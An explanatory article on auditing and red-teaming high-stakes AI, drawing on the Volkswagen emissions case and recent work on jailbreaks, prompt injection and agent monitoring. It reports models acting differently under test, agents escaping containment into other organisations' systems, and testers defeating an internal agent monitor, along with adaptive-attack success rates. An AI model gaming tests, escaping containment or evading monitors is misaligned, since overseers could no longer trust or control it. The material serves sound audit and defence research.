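# Auditing and adversarial testing of high-stakes AI systems

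## The basic terms: claims, audits, adversarial tests and gaming

In an audit of an AI system, someone independent of its maker examines whether the system does what the maker says it does. Adversarial testing is a deliberate search for inputs or situations in which the system fails. Both matter most for high-stakes AI systems, whose failure could seriously harm people. These include models that read medical scans, score loan applicants or steer cars, as well as frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. The hardest problem in this young practice is that a product can behave well while someone is testing it and badly the rest of the time. That problem is older than AI, and a family of diesel cars provides a well-documented example.

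### The Volkswagen case

To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and its application must include results from a laboratory test. The car runs on rollers through a fixed, public pattern of speeds called the drive cycle. The limit on nitrogen oxides, gases that contribute to smog and asthma, was 0.043 grams per kilometre for the diesel cars in this case.

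According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted in its January 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, managers realised that they could not meet new American emissions limits with a diesel that enough customers would want. From 2006, the company's engineers built software to detect the emissions test instead. The managers knew that regulators would use "specific, published drive cycles", which the software could be designed to recognise. It ran the emission controls in full when it detected a cycle and at much reduced strength on the road. In 2013 a manager approved using the steering wheel angle as a further signal, since the wheel is not turned when a car is tested on rollers.

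The outside check was small. European researchers had found diesel cars emitting four to seven times their limits on the road, and the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-governmental research group, wanted to know whether the same held in America. It hired engineers at West Virginia University. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) later put the award at about $69,387, a little over a third of the budget they had proposed. The team fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them around California. Two of the cars also went onto the rollers at the state's own certification laboratory. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported these averages, in grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre:

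| Where measured (limit 0.043) | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, official cycle | 0.022 | 0.016 | no test |
| Highway | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| Los Angeles streets | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Mountain road | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| San Diego streets | 1.480 | 0.675 | no test |
| San Francisco streets | no test | 0.815 | 0.053 |

Cars A and B passed comfortably in the laboratory, but on the road car A emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and car B 5 to 20 times. Instrument error cannot explain the gap, because when the portable and laboratory equipment were compared side by side on the rollers, they read 0.015 and 0.018 for car B. The team had scanned all three cars for fault codes and found none. Its report, dated 15 May 2014, did not name the makes. WVU Today (2015), in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, identified the two high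 emitters.

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014 and spent more than a year giving regulators false explanations, such as driving patterns and technical problems. The truth came out only after regulators threatened to refuse the certificates the company needed to sell its 2016 models. On 19 August 2015 an employee, against instructions, told California officials that some of the cars treated their exhaust differently on rollers and on the road. The company formally admitted this on 3 September, and the EPA issued a public notice of violation on 18 September. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit, that the company had sold about 590,000 of them, and that it agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* credits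 the university's measurements with raising questions about the cars' emissions.

### Claims and specifications

A claim is a statement about a system that a check should establish or refute. Volkswagen, for example, stated in its applications that, to the best of its belief, its emission-control designs would not contribute to an "unreasonable risk to public health or welfare" except as the standards allowed. Nobody can measure that claim as written. A specification is a claim precise enough to test or prove, such as "at most 0.043 grams per kilometre over the published cycle", which states the quantity, the threshold and the conditions.

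Engineers verify a system by checking that it meets its specification, and validate it by checking that the specification is the right one, so that a system which meets it also delivers what people wanted. The Volkswagens passed verification on the rollers, and California's laboratory could repeat the test cycle and get passing figures again. The problem was with validation, because the specification covered only that cycle and people breathe what cars emit in traffic.

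American law already banned "defeat devices", which it defined, with some exceptions, as controls that weaken emission reduction in conditions a driver can reasonably expect to meet. The certification test covered only some of those conditions. As Thompson and colleagues point out, no US rule required anyone to check passenger cars on the road, although such a rule existed for heavy vehicles.

Validation questions often have no clear answer. Car C stayed near the limit on most routes but emitted about ten times the limit on the mountain road. Whether a car should have to meet the limit on a long climb depends on what the rule is for, so further measurement will not settle the question.

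Writers on AI use "verification" more loosely. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) apply it to confirming any specific claim, such as how much computation went into training a model. They also warn that if a company claims only to have thought about safety before releasing a system, confirming the claim is worth little.

### An insurer's model

Suppose an insurer builds a model and uses it to approve or deny insurance claims, which are policyholders' requests for payment. The word "claim" by itself still means a statement about a system. The insurer makes two claims about its model: that it denies fewer than 1% of valid insurance claims, and that it treats policyholders under 65 the same as those 65 or over.

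The accuracy claim has a number in it but is not yet a specification. Someone has to say who decides that an insurance claim was valid, which version of the model the figure describes and over what period, and whether a request that sits unanswered for six months counts as a denial. Equal treatment needs more work still. One reasonable reading is that the denial rates for valid insurance claims in the two groups differ by no more than half a percentage point. In symbols, the two specifications are:

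Pr(denied | valid) < 0.01

|Pr(denied | valid, under 65) − Pr(denied | valid, 65 or over)| ≤ 0.005

Either can be true while the other is false. Suppose a model reviews 100,000 valid insurance claims, 90,000 from the younger group and 10,000 from the older. If it denies 450 from the younger group (0.5%) and 400 from the older (4%), it has wrongly denied 0.85% overall. The accuracy claim is true, but the model is eight times as likely to deny a valid insurance claim from an older policyholder. If it wrongly denied 5% in both groups, it would treat them equally, but the accuracy claim would be false.

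Both specifications also leave validation unresolved. Neither covers invalid insurance claims, so a model that approves every request would satisfy both and bankrupt the insurer. Equal treatment could also mean that the two groups have the same denial rate across all requests, valid or not. If 10% of the younger group's requests and 20% of the older group's are invalid, a model that never makes a mistake denies 10% and 20%, so it passes on the first reading of equal treatment and fails on the second. An auditor who reports that the model "treats the groups equally" therefore tells the public very little without saying which reading the audit measured.

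### Audits, adversarial tests and proofs

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" more narrowly, for an examination of what a system does, mostly after release. It uses "assurance" for the broader work of also examining how people built the system. The broad sense of "audit" is more useful for high-stakes systems. Exhaust measurements revealed Volkswagen's excess emissions, but the decision to conceal them was made in meetings and e-mails. An auditor of the insurer would likewise compare the model's verdicts on a sample of past insurance claims with those of independent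 adjusters, and would also ask which files staff remove before they reach the model.

In adversarial testing, which practitioners also call red teaming, the tester chooses inputs that might make the system violate its specification, whether or not they are typical. A tester might take a real hospital bill and vary its wording and layout until the model wrongly denies payment. What that failure proves depends on the claim being tested. One wrongful denial refutes "the model never denies a valid insurance claim". It does not refute "the model denies fewer than 1% of valid insurance claims", because searching for failures reveals little about how often they occur in ordinary use. The West Virginia team's testing was not adversarial in this sense, since the team drove ordinary routes to measure emissions in ordinary driving. An adversarial tester would have kept the car on the rollers and altered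 the test cycle a little at a time until the emissions jumped. A week after its notice to Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would include screening for defeat devices in its oversight of manufacturers.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by software, that a model of a system meets a specification for every input in a stated set. The model is a mathematical description of the system, which for a neural network can be the network itself. For the insurer, the specification might be that changing a policyholder's age group alone never changes the decision. A proof would cover every file in the set, including files that no tester would think of trying. It would not cover files outside the set, or show whether the system infers age from other entries, such as a pension. A proof also doesn't fix a poor specification. It could have been correctly proved that the Volkswagens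 stayed under the limit throughout the published cycle, even though they exceeded it on the road.

### Gaming, and two demands on a check

Gaming means improving the result of a check without improving what the check is meant to measure. Brundage and colleagues connect it to Goodhart's law, the observation that people who have to meet a target tend to optimise the target and neglect the outcome it was meant to promote. Volkswagen gamed its test on purpose, but gaming can also be unintentional. Engineers acting in good faith can spend months tuning the insurer's model against the same 2,000 test files and raise its score only on those files.

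A useful check therefore has to be auditable, so that an outsider can confirm what the auditor did and found. It also has to resist gaming, which means that its result is still informative when the tested party is trying hard to pass.

A check can meet either demand without meeting the other. If a regulator publishes 2,000 old insurance files with the correct decisions, anyone with access to the model can run it on them and get the same score. That makes the check auditable, but the developer may have trained the model on the answers. If an inspector instead slips 2,000 invented files into the insurer's ordinary post, tells nobody which they are, destroys the notes and announces a pass, the insurer has no chance to prepare. But no outsider can tell whether the inspector graded the files correctly, took a bribe, or sent any files at all. Openness makes a check easier to audit but also tends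 to make it easier to game, and people disagree about how much of a test to keep secret.

The road measurements met both demands because the team published its routes, instruments and figures, and the cars' software was designed to detect laboratory tests. If regulators had adopted those five routes as the official test, a car with satellite positioning could have recognised them too. A European Commission working group was already considering randomly generated laboratory cycles, which manufacturers cannot know beforehand but outsiders can inspect afterwards.

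### The parties and what they want

The developer, the party that builds or operates the system, wants to pass at low cost and keep its trade secrets. An honest developer also has a reason to want a check that is hard to game. Brundage and colleagues argue that without one, careless competitors can make the same claims for less money. Users want to be able to rely on the result, which they cannot reproduce themselves. In the insurer's case, the users are the staff who act on the model's decisions. Policyholders can be harmed by the model's errors, although they never chose it.

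An attacker looks for one particular failure and doesn't care about average performance. In the insurer's case, the attacker is a fraudster looking for a kind of false request that the model will pay, a danger that neither of the insurer's two claims addresses. Adversarial testers play the attacker's role on behalf of everyone else, usually with less time and less at stake than real attackers.

The model itself counts as a party when it can recognise a test, as current frontier models often can. Volkswagen's software followed a rule that engineers had written, but a trained model can come to behave differently under test without anyone writing such a rule. The model counts as a party whether or not it has wishes, because training may have favoured behaviour that depends on whether a test seems to be under way, and the auditor has to plan for that as for a developer who cheats.

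An auditor wants to be right but may also want to be hired again, and these aims can conflict when the audited company pays. Kim and colleagues describe a related trade-off between a company's own auditors, who can see the data but have a conflict of interest, and third parties, who may be impartial but lack access to critical information. The West Virginia engineers were third parties who had the cars and the exhaust but not the software. They listed a catalyst that was too small among the possible reasons for car B's emissions.

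## What outside auditors can see and conclude

The West Virginia engineers had the cars but not the software. An auditor of an AI system is in the same position if the developer allows only black-box access, which means the auditor can send inputs to the model and see its outputs. Some auditors see much more, and how much they see determines which claims they can check.

### Kinds of access

Suppose an auditor has black-box access to the insurer's model and 5,000 past files that independent adjusters have sorted into valid and invalid requests. The auditor can run the files through the model and count the wrongful denials in each age group, which gives direct evidence on both of the insurer's claims. The auditor can also submit one file twice, changing only the policyholder's age. If the verdicts differ, age affects at least some decisions.

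This evidence concerns whichever model answers the auditor's queries. The auditor can't tell whether the same model handles real requests, or what happens to a file before the model reads it. If clerks reject all handwritten requests themselves, those denials never show up in a black-box test.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives further reasons to let auditors see more than a model's outputs. With outputs alone, an auditor can't test the model separately from the filters around it, gets few clues to the cause of a failure, and has to look for failures largely by trial and error. An auditor with white-box access, to the model's weights and internal computations, can search much more efficiently by calculating which small change to an input would change the output most. Casper and colleagues also ask for access to the code, data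 and documents behind a model, which they call outside-the-box access.

For the insurer, white-box access would help most in checking for equal treatment. The model may infer a policyholder's age from a pension payment even if it never receives the age directly. The auditor can test for this by training a small program to predict age from the model's internal activity. If the program succeeds, that activity contains information about age, and the auditor can alter the relevant part to see whether the verdicts change. The auditor would still need files to estimate the denial rate, because the weights don't show what valid requests look like in a normal month.

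Grey-box access lies between black-box and white-box access and may include the numerical scores behind each output. Suppose a model denies every request that scores above 0.5, and valid requests mostly score 0.48 for older policyholders and 0.2 for younger ones. An auditor who sees only the decisions may find the same denial rate in both groups, and would miss the risk that a slight change to the model could wrongly deny many older people.

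The auditor can use documents to learn what the insurer's own figures mean. They may show whether an unanswered request counted as a denial, or whether an earlier test gave a worse rate than the published one. They can't show that anyone follows the written procedure, so the auditor also needs to talk to people, such as the clerk who knows that handwritten requests never reach the model. For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. In Chiodo's view, an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none, and auditors mainly need access to people.

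Finally, the insurer could give the auditor access to its live internal systems. The auditor could then follow a test file from the post room to the payment, confirm that the model under test is the one in use, and count real denials in the logs. This comes closest to settling the accuracy claim, but someone still has to judge which denied requests were valid, and no amount of access would show which interpretation of equal treatment is right.

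### Levels of assurance

An auditor with good access can still examine the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor takes a part for the whole. The auditor's finding is then true of the part examined but misleading about the company. They describe four ways to make this error, and each could happen at the insurer. The insurer might offer its main model for audit while a cheaper one decides dental requests. It might change the approval threshold a week after the auditor leaves. The model and the queueing software might each work properly but together deny every request that waits too long. Or the insurer might protect its website well but its model weights poorly, so that a fraudster steals a copy of the model and practises on it.

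Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state how much it has ruled out. They propose four AI Assurance Levels for companies that develop frontier models, and attach cost estimates that they describe as very uncertain:

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, some internal information | Standard tests of one system found no glaring problem | Any intentional concealment; abilities that only skilled testers can draw out | $300,000–600,000 |
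| 2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal records, interviews across departments, some monitoring | In the areas sampled, the company did what it said it did | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | The company's claims are very likely true, and it has hidden no major training run | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
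| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware inspection, unannounced visits | The company complies even if it is trying hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor trusts the company. At level 1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. At level 2 the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the audited model is the deployed one, but still assumes that nobody is actively lying. A level 3 auditor assumes only that the monitoring works and that at least one of several auditors is honest and competent. From this level on, Brundage and colleagues would also require someone other than the audited company to fund the audit. They compare level 4 to verifying arms control treaties, and one use they have in mind is an agreement on AI safety between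 the United States and China.

They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general. Level 2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, such as those that produced a system within three months of the state of the art in the past year. In January 2026, they expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026 and thought levels 3 and 4 might become feasible in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

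Auditors can reach a true finding through access inside a company or through evidence the company doesn't control. Road tests exposed Volkswagen's emissions without any help from the company, whereas a level 2 audit could well have missed its concealed software. Similarly, a patients' group could collect denial letters from the insurer's policyholders without asking the insurer for anything. The letters could reveal a kind of denial that the official audit never covered, though they would not give a denial rate, since people whose claims were paid have little reason to write in.

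### The argument for embedded assessments

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a frontier developer, usually in its offices, with roughly the access of an employee who does similar risk work. The argument has several premises, some better supported than others.

The starting premise is that much of the risk arises inside the company, whether or not it releases the model. Developers use their most capable models to write code, run experiments and train other models. There is good evidence for this premise. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were each testing models that got into other organisations' systems through weak or misconfigured containment.

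The next premise is that outsiders can't assess these risks through a remote connection to a model, because they can't see which tools the company gives the model or who is monitoring it. A developer could build a copy of its internal environment for remote evaluators, but they would struggle to confirm that the copy was faithful, and the original changes constantly.

Charnock and colleagues argue that deep access is safer on site. A remote evaluator needs credentials, which an attacker can steal. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and has done most of the embedded work so far, reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys, which gave access only to public models, and had later probed its infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. On site, a developer can issue its own laptops, escort visitors and control what leaves the building. Charnock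 and colleagues concede that visitors also overhear conversations and see systems outside their remit, so on-site access exposes more secret information even though it lowers the risk of theft.

Charnock and colleagues also expect evaluators to learn more on site, where they can question the engineer who built the system and follow up on surprising answers. This is plausible, but the effect of being on site is hard to separate from the effect of deeper access. Remote evaluators can ask questions too, and Charnock and colleagues claim only that being on site makes this easier. Staff may also censor themselves in front of evaluators or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators can't see.

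The last premise is that the costs are manageable, as other industries have shown. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. The federal bank supervisor keeps a continuous presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets, and American slaughterhouses may not operate without a federal inspector present. These precedents show that a permanent presence is practical, but those inspectors work for the state and don't need an invitation, whereas an evaluator embedded at an AI company so far does. Charnock and colleagues recognize part of this problem: if developers choose when to host a review, they may choose times when they expect a good result.

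They therefore conclude that developers should start hosting evaluators now and do so continuously. The evaluators should examine at least the monitoring of AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks on their own), the security limits on those agents, and whether models reliably pursue the goals their developers intended. The evaluators should also publish a detailed report at least quarterly and take serious unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body.

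Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, raises the more basic objection that talk of "auditing" is premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that AI companies don't usually make structured claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. METR had earlier declined to call its own work auditing in a forum post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. The objection applies less to the insurer, whose claims come with numbers, than to a frontier developer, where embedded evaluators may have all the access they want but no specification to check against.

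### The two pilots

In March 2026 one METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. Charnock and colleagues report that changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's traffic, which made that traffic much less likely to be monitored. They also report that a bug left some subordinate agents unmonitored and that simple tricks against the monitors worked very well. METR called the first flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which supports the case for giving auditors access to live systems. The exercise was narrow, however, and METR's account doesn't mention any test of whether people act on the alarms the monitors raise.

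OpenAI hosted the second pilot after agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in unusual detail. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in July and August. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to give them fuller records after they complained of gaps.

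Charnock and colleagues received about 1,300 complete transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. This was too much for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also report that they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's response. The investigation therefore provides strong evidence about how the agents behaved in one week of July, but almost none about whether OpenAI has fixed the causes.

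A reader commenting on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for these terms and asked for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes, can demand. Outside auditors have since gained more access, though still by invitation. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The same month, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team has six members, and Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

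### Capture and payment

Chiodo insists that auditors need access to a company's staff, but also thinks that working on site among them will spoil the auditors' judgment. The auditors get a badge, go to staff drinks on Fridays and make friends whom they would then have to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating the evaluators, making them wait before they can join a company they have assessed, and having colleagues who never worked on site review the findings. Each of these measures has drawbacks, because a new evaluator has to learn the company's systems from the beginning and few people have the necessary skills.

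The best evidence that the need for future access can influence auditors comes from METR's own report on OpenAI. In a footnote, METR says that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that its staff worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though METR stands by its substantive conclusions. The investigators had spent six days on the premises, so friendship is an unlikely cause. The pressure came from OpenAI's ability to refuse future investigations, which rotating staff would not change.

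Evaluators who depend on companies' goodwill can still publish findings those companies would presumably rather not read, as METR has done. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied information, concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without human knowledge or permission. However, outsiders can't know how much milder the wording became before publication.

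Payment is the more familiar threat to an auditor's independence. METR takes no money from the companies it assesses, and in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in funding commitments raised over six months. It does accept free use of the companies' models, worth roughly $400,000 in OpenAI's case. This is not a fee, since METR used the models for the investigation itself, but it means the company being assessed supplies much of the research budget. Under Anthropic's stated criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. An ordinary insurer will find it harder to meet such a standard. Philanthropists are unlikely to fund an audit of its claims department, so the insurer will probably pay the auditor itself unless a regulator arranges something else.

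### Redaction

The hardest case so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

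Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that this evidence had been removed and to state whether its findings depended heavily on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

A reader can therefore see that evidence was redacted and roughly where, but can't check what it was. The published evidence includes a benchmark index, on which METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. For the rest, readers have to rely on METR's judgment. METR itself warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. Cotra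 had warned against this situation in September, arguing that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgments.

Developers have real reasons for redacting. Anthropic says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It told METR that the redactions in this case aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers." OpenAI cited intellectual property when it allowed METR to quote only thirty passages of its agents' raw reasoning. Charnock and colleagues think that legal precedents could also make developers wary of sharing records at all. In one case, a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach.

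The concern about helping competitors is reasonable on safety grounds as well, since a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could speed up everyone else's. But it applies to nearly everything an outsider would need to check the finding, because the evidence that a method works is also what a rival would like to know. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has promised that the company won't redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Edwards expects that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". The public can't tell from a redacted page who is right.

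It can help if a second outsider reads the unredacted report. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR received Anthropic's unredacted report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 and judged that it generally represented the evidence clearly. When METR writes the report, someone else has to review it. Brundage and colleagues propose sending unredacted audit reports to the company's board and in some cases to regulators, and at level 3 an oversight body could inspect the audit itself. Cryptographic methods can prove some facts about a model while keeping the model secret, but they can't verify an evaluator's interpretation of fifteen interviews.

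### What law and promises require

Outside audits were entirely voluntary until recently, and most still are. Illinois has gone furthest in requiring them. Its law SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. Morrison Foerster (July 2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls it the first state law of its kind, with audits starting in 2028. A compliance audit can establish that a company has the required framework, but determining whether the framework is any good requires validation, which the audit requirement doesn't cover.

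Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" evaluate their models. This is narrower than an audit of the company, because it only requires them to let outsiders test the models.

In a September 2026 accord, American companies also promised the White House that they would work with independent auditors or evaluators. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check against. Separately, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have both committed their companies to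 giving independent evaluators employee-like access, though neither promise binds a successor.

None of these duties would apply to the insurer, because it doesn't develop frontier models. The law most likely to affect such a company is the EU's AI Act, which requires a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements) before a high-risk system goes on the market. As passed in 2024, the Act applied this requirement to most high-risk uses from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 at the latest. The list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance, but does not name decisions on insurance claims. For most uses on the list, the company that provides the system carries out the assessment itself.

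## What adversarial testing shows

An auditor with good access still has to decide how hard to try to break the system. Suppose the insurer adds a fraud filter and now claims that its model never pays a forged hospital bill. A single paid forgery would refute this claim. A tester submits 200 forgeries and the insurer pays none. That result means little until the tester explains who forged the bills, what the forgers knew about the filter and how often they could retry.

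### Threat models

A threat model states the goal, knowledge, access and budget of the attacker that a test should represent. In the insurer's case, the goal is to get a forged bill paid. Knowledge covers whether the fraudster has heard of the filter and understands how it works. Access might be black-box, if the fraudster sees only the letters that announce decisions, or white-box, if the fraudster has stolen the model's weights. The budget covers money, time, skill and the number of bills the fraudster can send before someone notices.

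If a fraudster who sees only the letters gets a forgery paid, the claim also fails against every better-equipped attacker, since a fraudster who also had the weights could ignore them and send the same bill. A failed attack is mainly evidence about weaker attackers. If skilled testers with the weights and a month to work fail to get a forgery paid, amateurs who see only the letters would probably fail too, but a failure by amateurs is almost no evidence that experts would fail.

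A tester can also have more power or access than the threat model allows. If the insurer claims only that outsiders can't defraud it, a forgery that works when an employee gets it past the post room doesn't refute that claim.

Even within the stated threat model, a failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because the tester may have missed the attack that works. The model may also have recognised that it was being tested and behaved unusually well. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe this recognition, called evaluation awareness, as a growing obstacle to safety testing.

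### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The easiest adversarial test to run uses the same prewritten attacks on every system. Anyone can repeat it and compare the scores. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the defence, makes an attempt and uses what went wrong to revise the next one. Fraudsters work this way, as do most people who badly want something that a system has just refused them.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured how much the difference matters. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 recent defences for language models. Some are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users get a model to do something its developer has forbidden. Others are meant to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in an e-mail or web page that the model reads while working for someone else.

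Three of the defences add instructions or markings to the text the model reads, and three retrain the model on examples of attacks. Four put a separate filter around the model, and two use a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Most of their designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but Nasr and colleagues got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, a model retrained to resist prompt injection, the attackers' success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Against Circuit Breakers, which retrains a model to resist jailbreaks, it reached 100%.

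For eight set-ups, Nasr and colleagues also ran a fixed attack and an adaptive one on the same simulated office tasks. The adaptive attack was an automated search that could make up to 800 attempts per task. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which the attacker succeeded:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
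| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| MELON (runs the model twice and compares) | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack failed every time, even with no defence in place, so a useless filter tested against it would have received a perfect score. The adaptive search succeeded on roughly half to four fifths of the tasks, typically within about 110 attempts.

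Secrecy did little to protect MELON. On another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded against it 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. Computer security has long assumed that attackers know the design of the system they attack, and a defender who relies on keeping the design secret can't check who has learned it.

Engineers also use automated search to find failures in aircraft systems, but against language models people still have an advantage. Nasr and colleagues held a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. An automated search program also attempted 29 of the contest's scenarios and succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in each. The comparison favors the humans, because many people tried each scenario and the program had a single run. Of the three people who attempted all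 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the program beat the other two.

These results don't show that every possible defence fails. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the model settles its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack could not have worked on most of the selected tasks. Such designs suit a limited range of jobs, but where they are suitable, they protect the system through how it is built, without having to recognise attacks.

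Results from 2026 show lower success rates on newer models, but the same gap between first attempts and sustained ones. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li set AI attackers against three frontier models in 21 scenarios. The attackers succeeded 0–1% of the time on the first attempt and 8.3–19.0% of the time when they had 15 rounds to adapt. Repetition alone could explain part of the increase, since 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once about 14% of the time. Three attacking models together also found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so a tester who uses only one attacker may miss more than half of the attacks that would succeed.

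The averages also hide how much models can differ in a single scenario. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall rates, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attackers beat Opus 60% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 7% of the time. A buyer whose use resembled that scenario would learn little from the overall rates.

Fixed attacks are still useful for exposing weak systems. In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI tested flagship models from four companies with 1,500 fixed attacks assembled from widely known methods. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports how many were universal jailbreaks, meaning that a single method worked on at least 75% of the forbidden requests in a domain such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Of 1,000 attacks assembled at random, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 500 that one experienced tester put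 together, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 for Gemini. None of the 1,500 was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The results for Grok and Gemini would refute any claim that those models resist well-known attacks. The clean results are harder to interpret, because Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to their target. One was an automated attack that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had announced in February 2026. It generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

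### Attack effort

If a determined attacker always gets through eventually, testers can't compare systems by whether they were broken. They therefore measure how much work the attack took, in expert hours, attempts or money.

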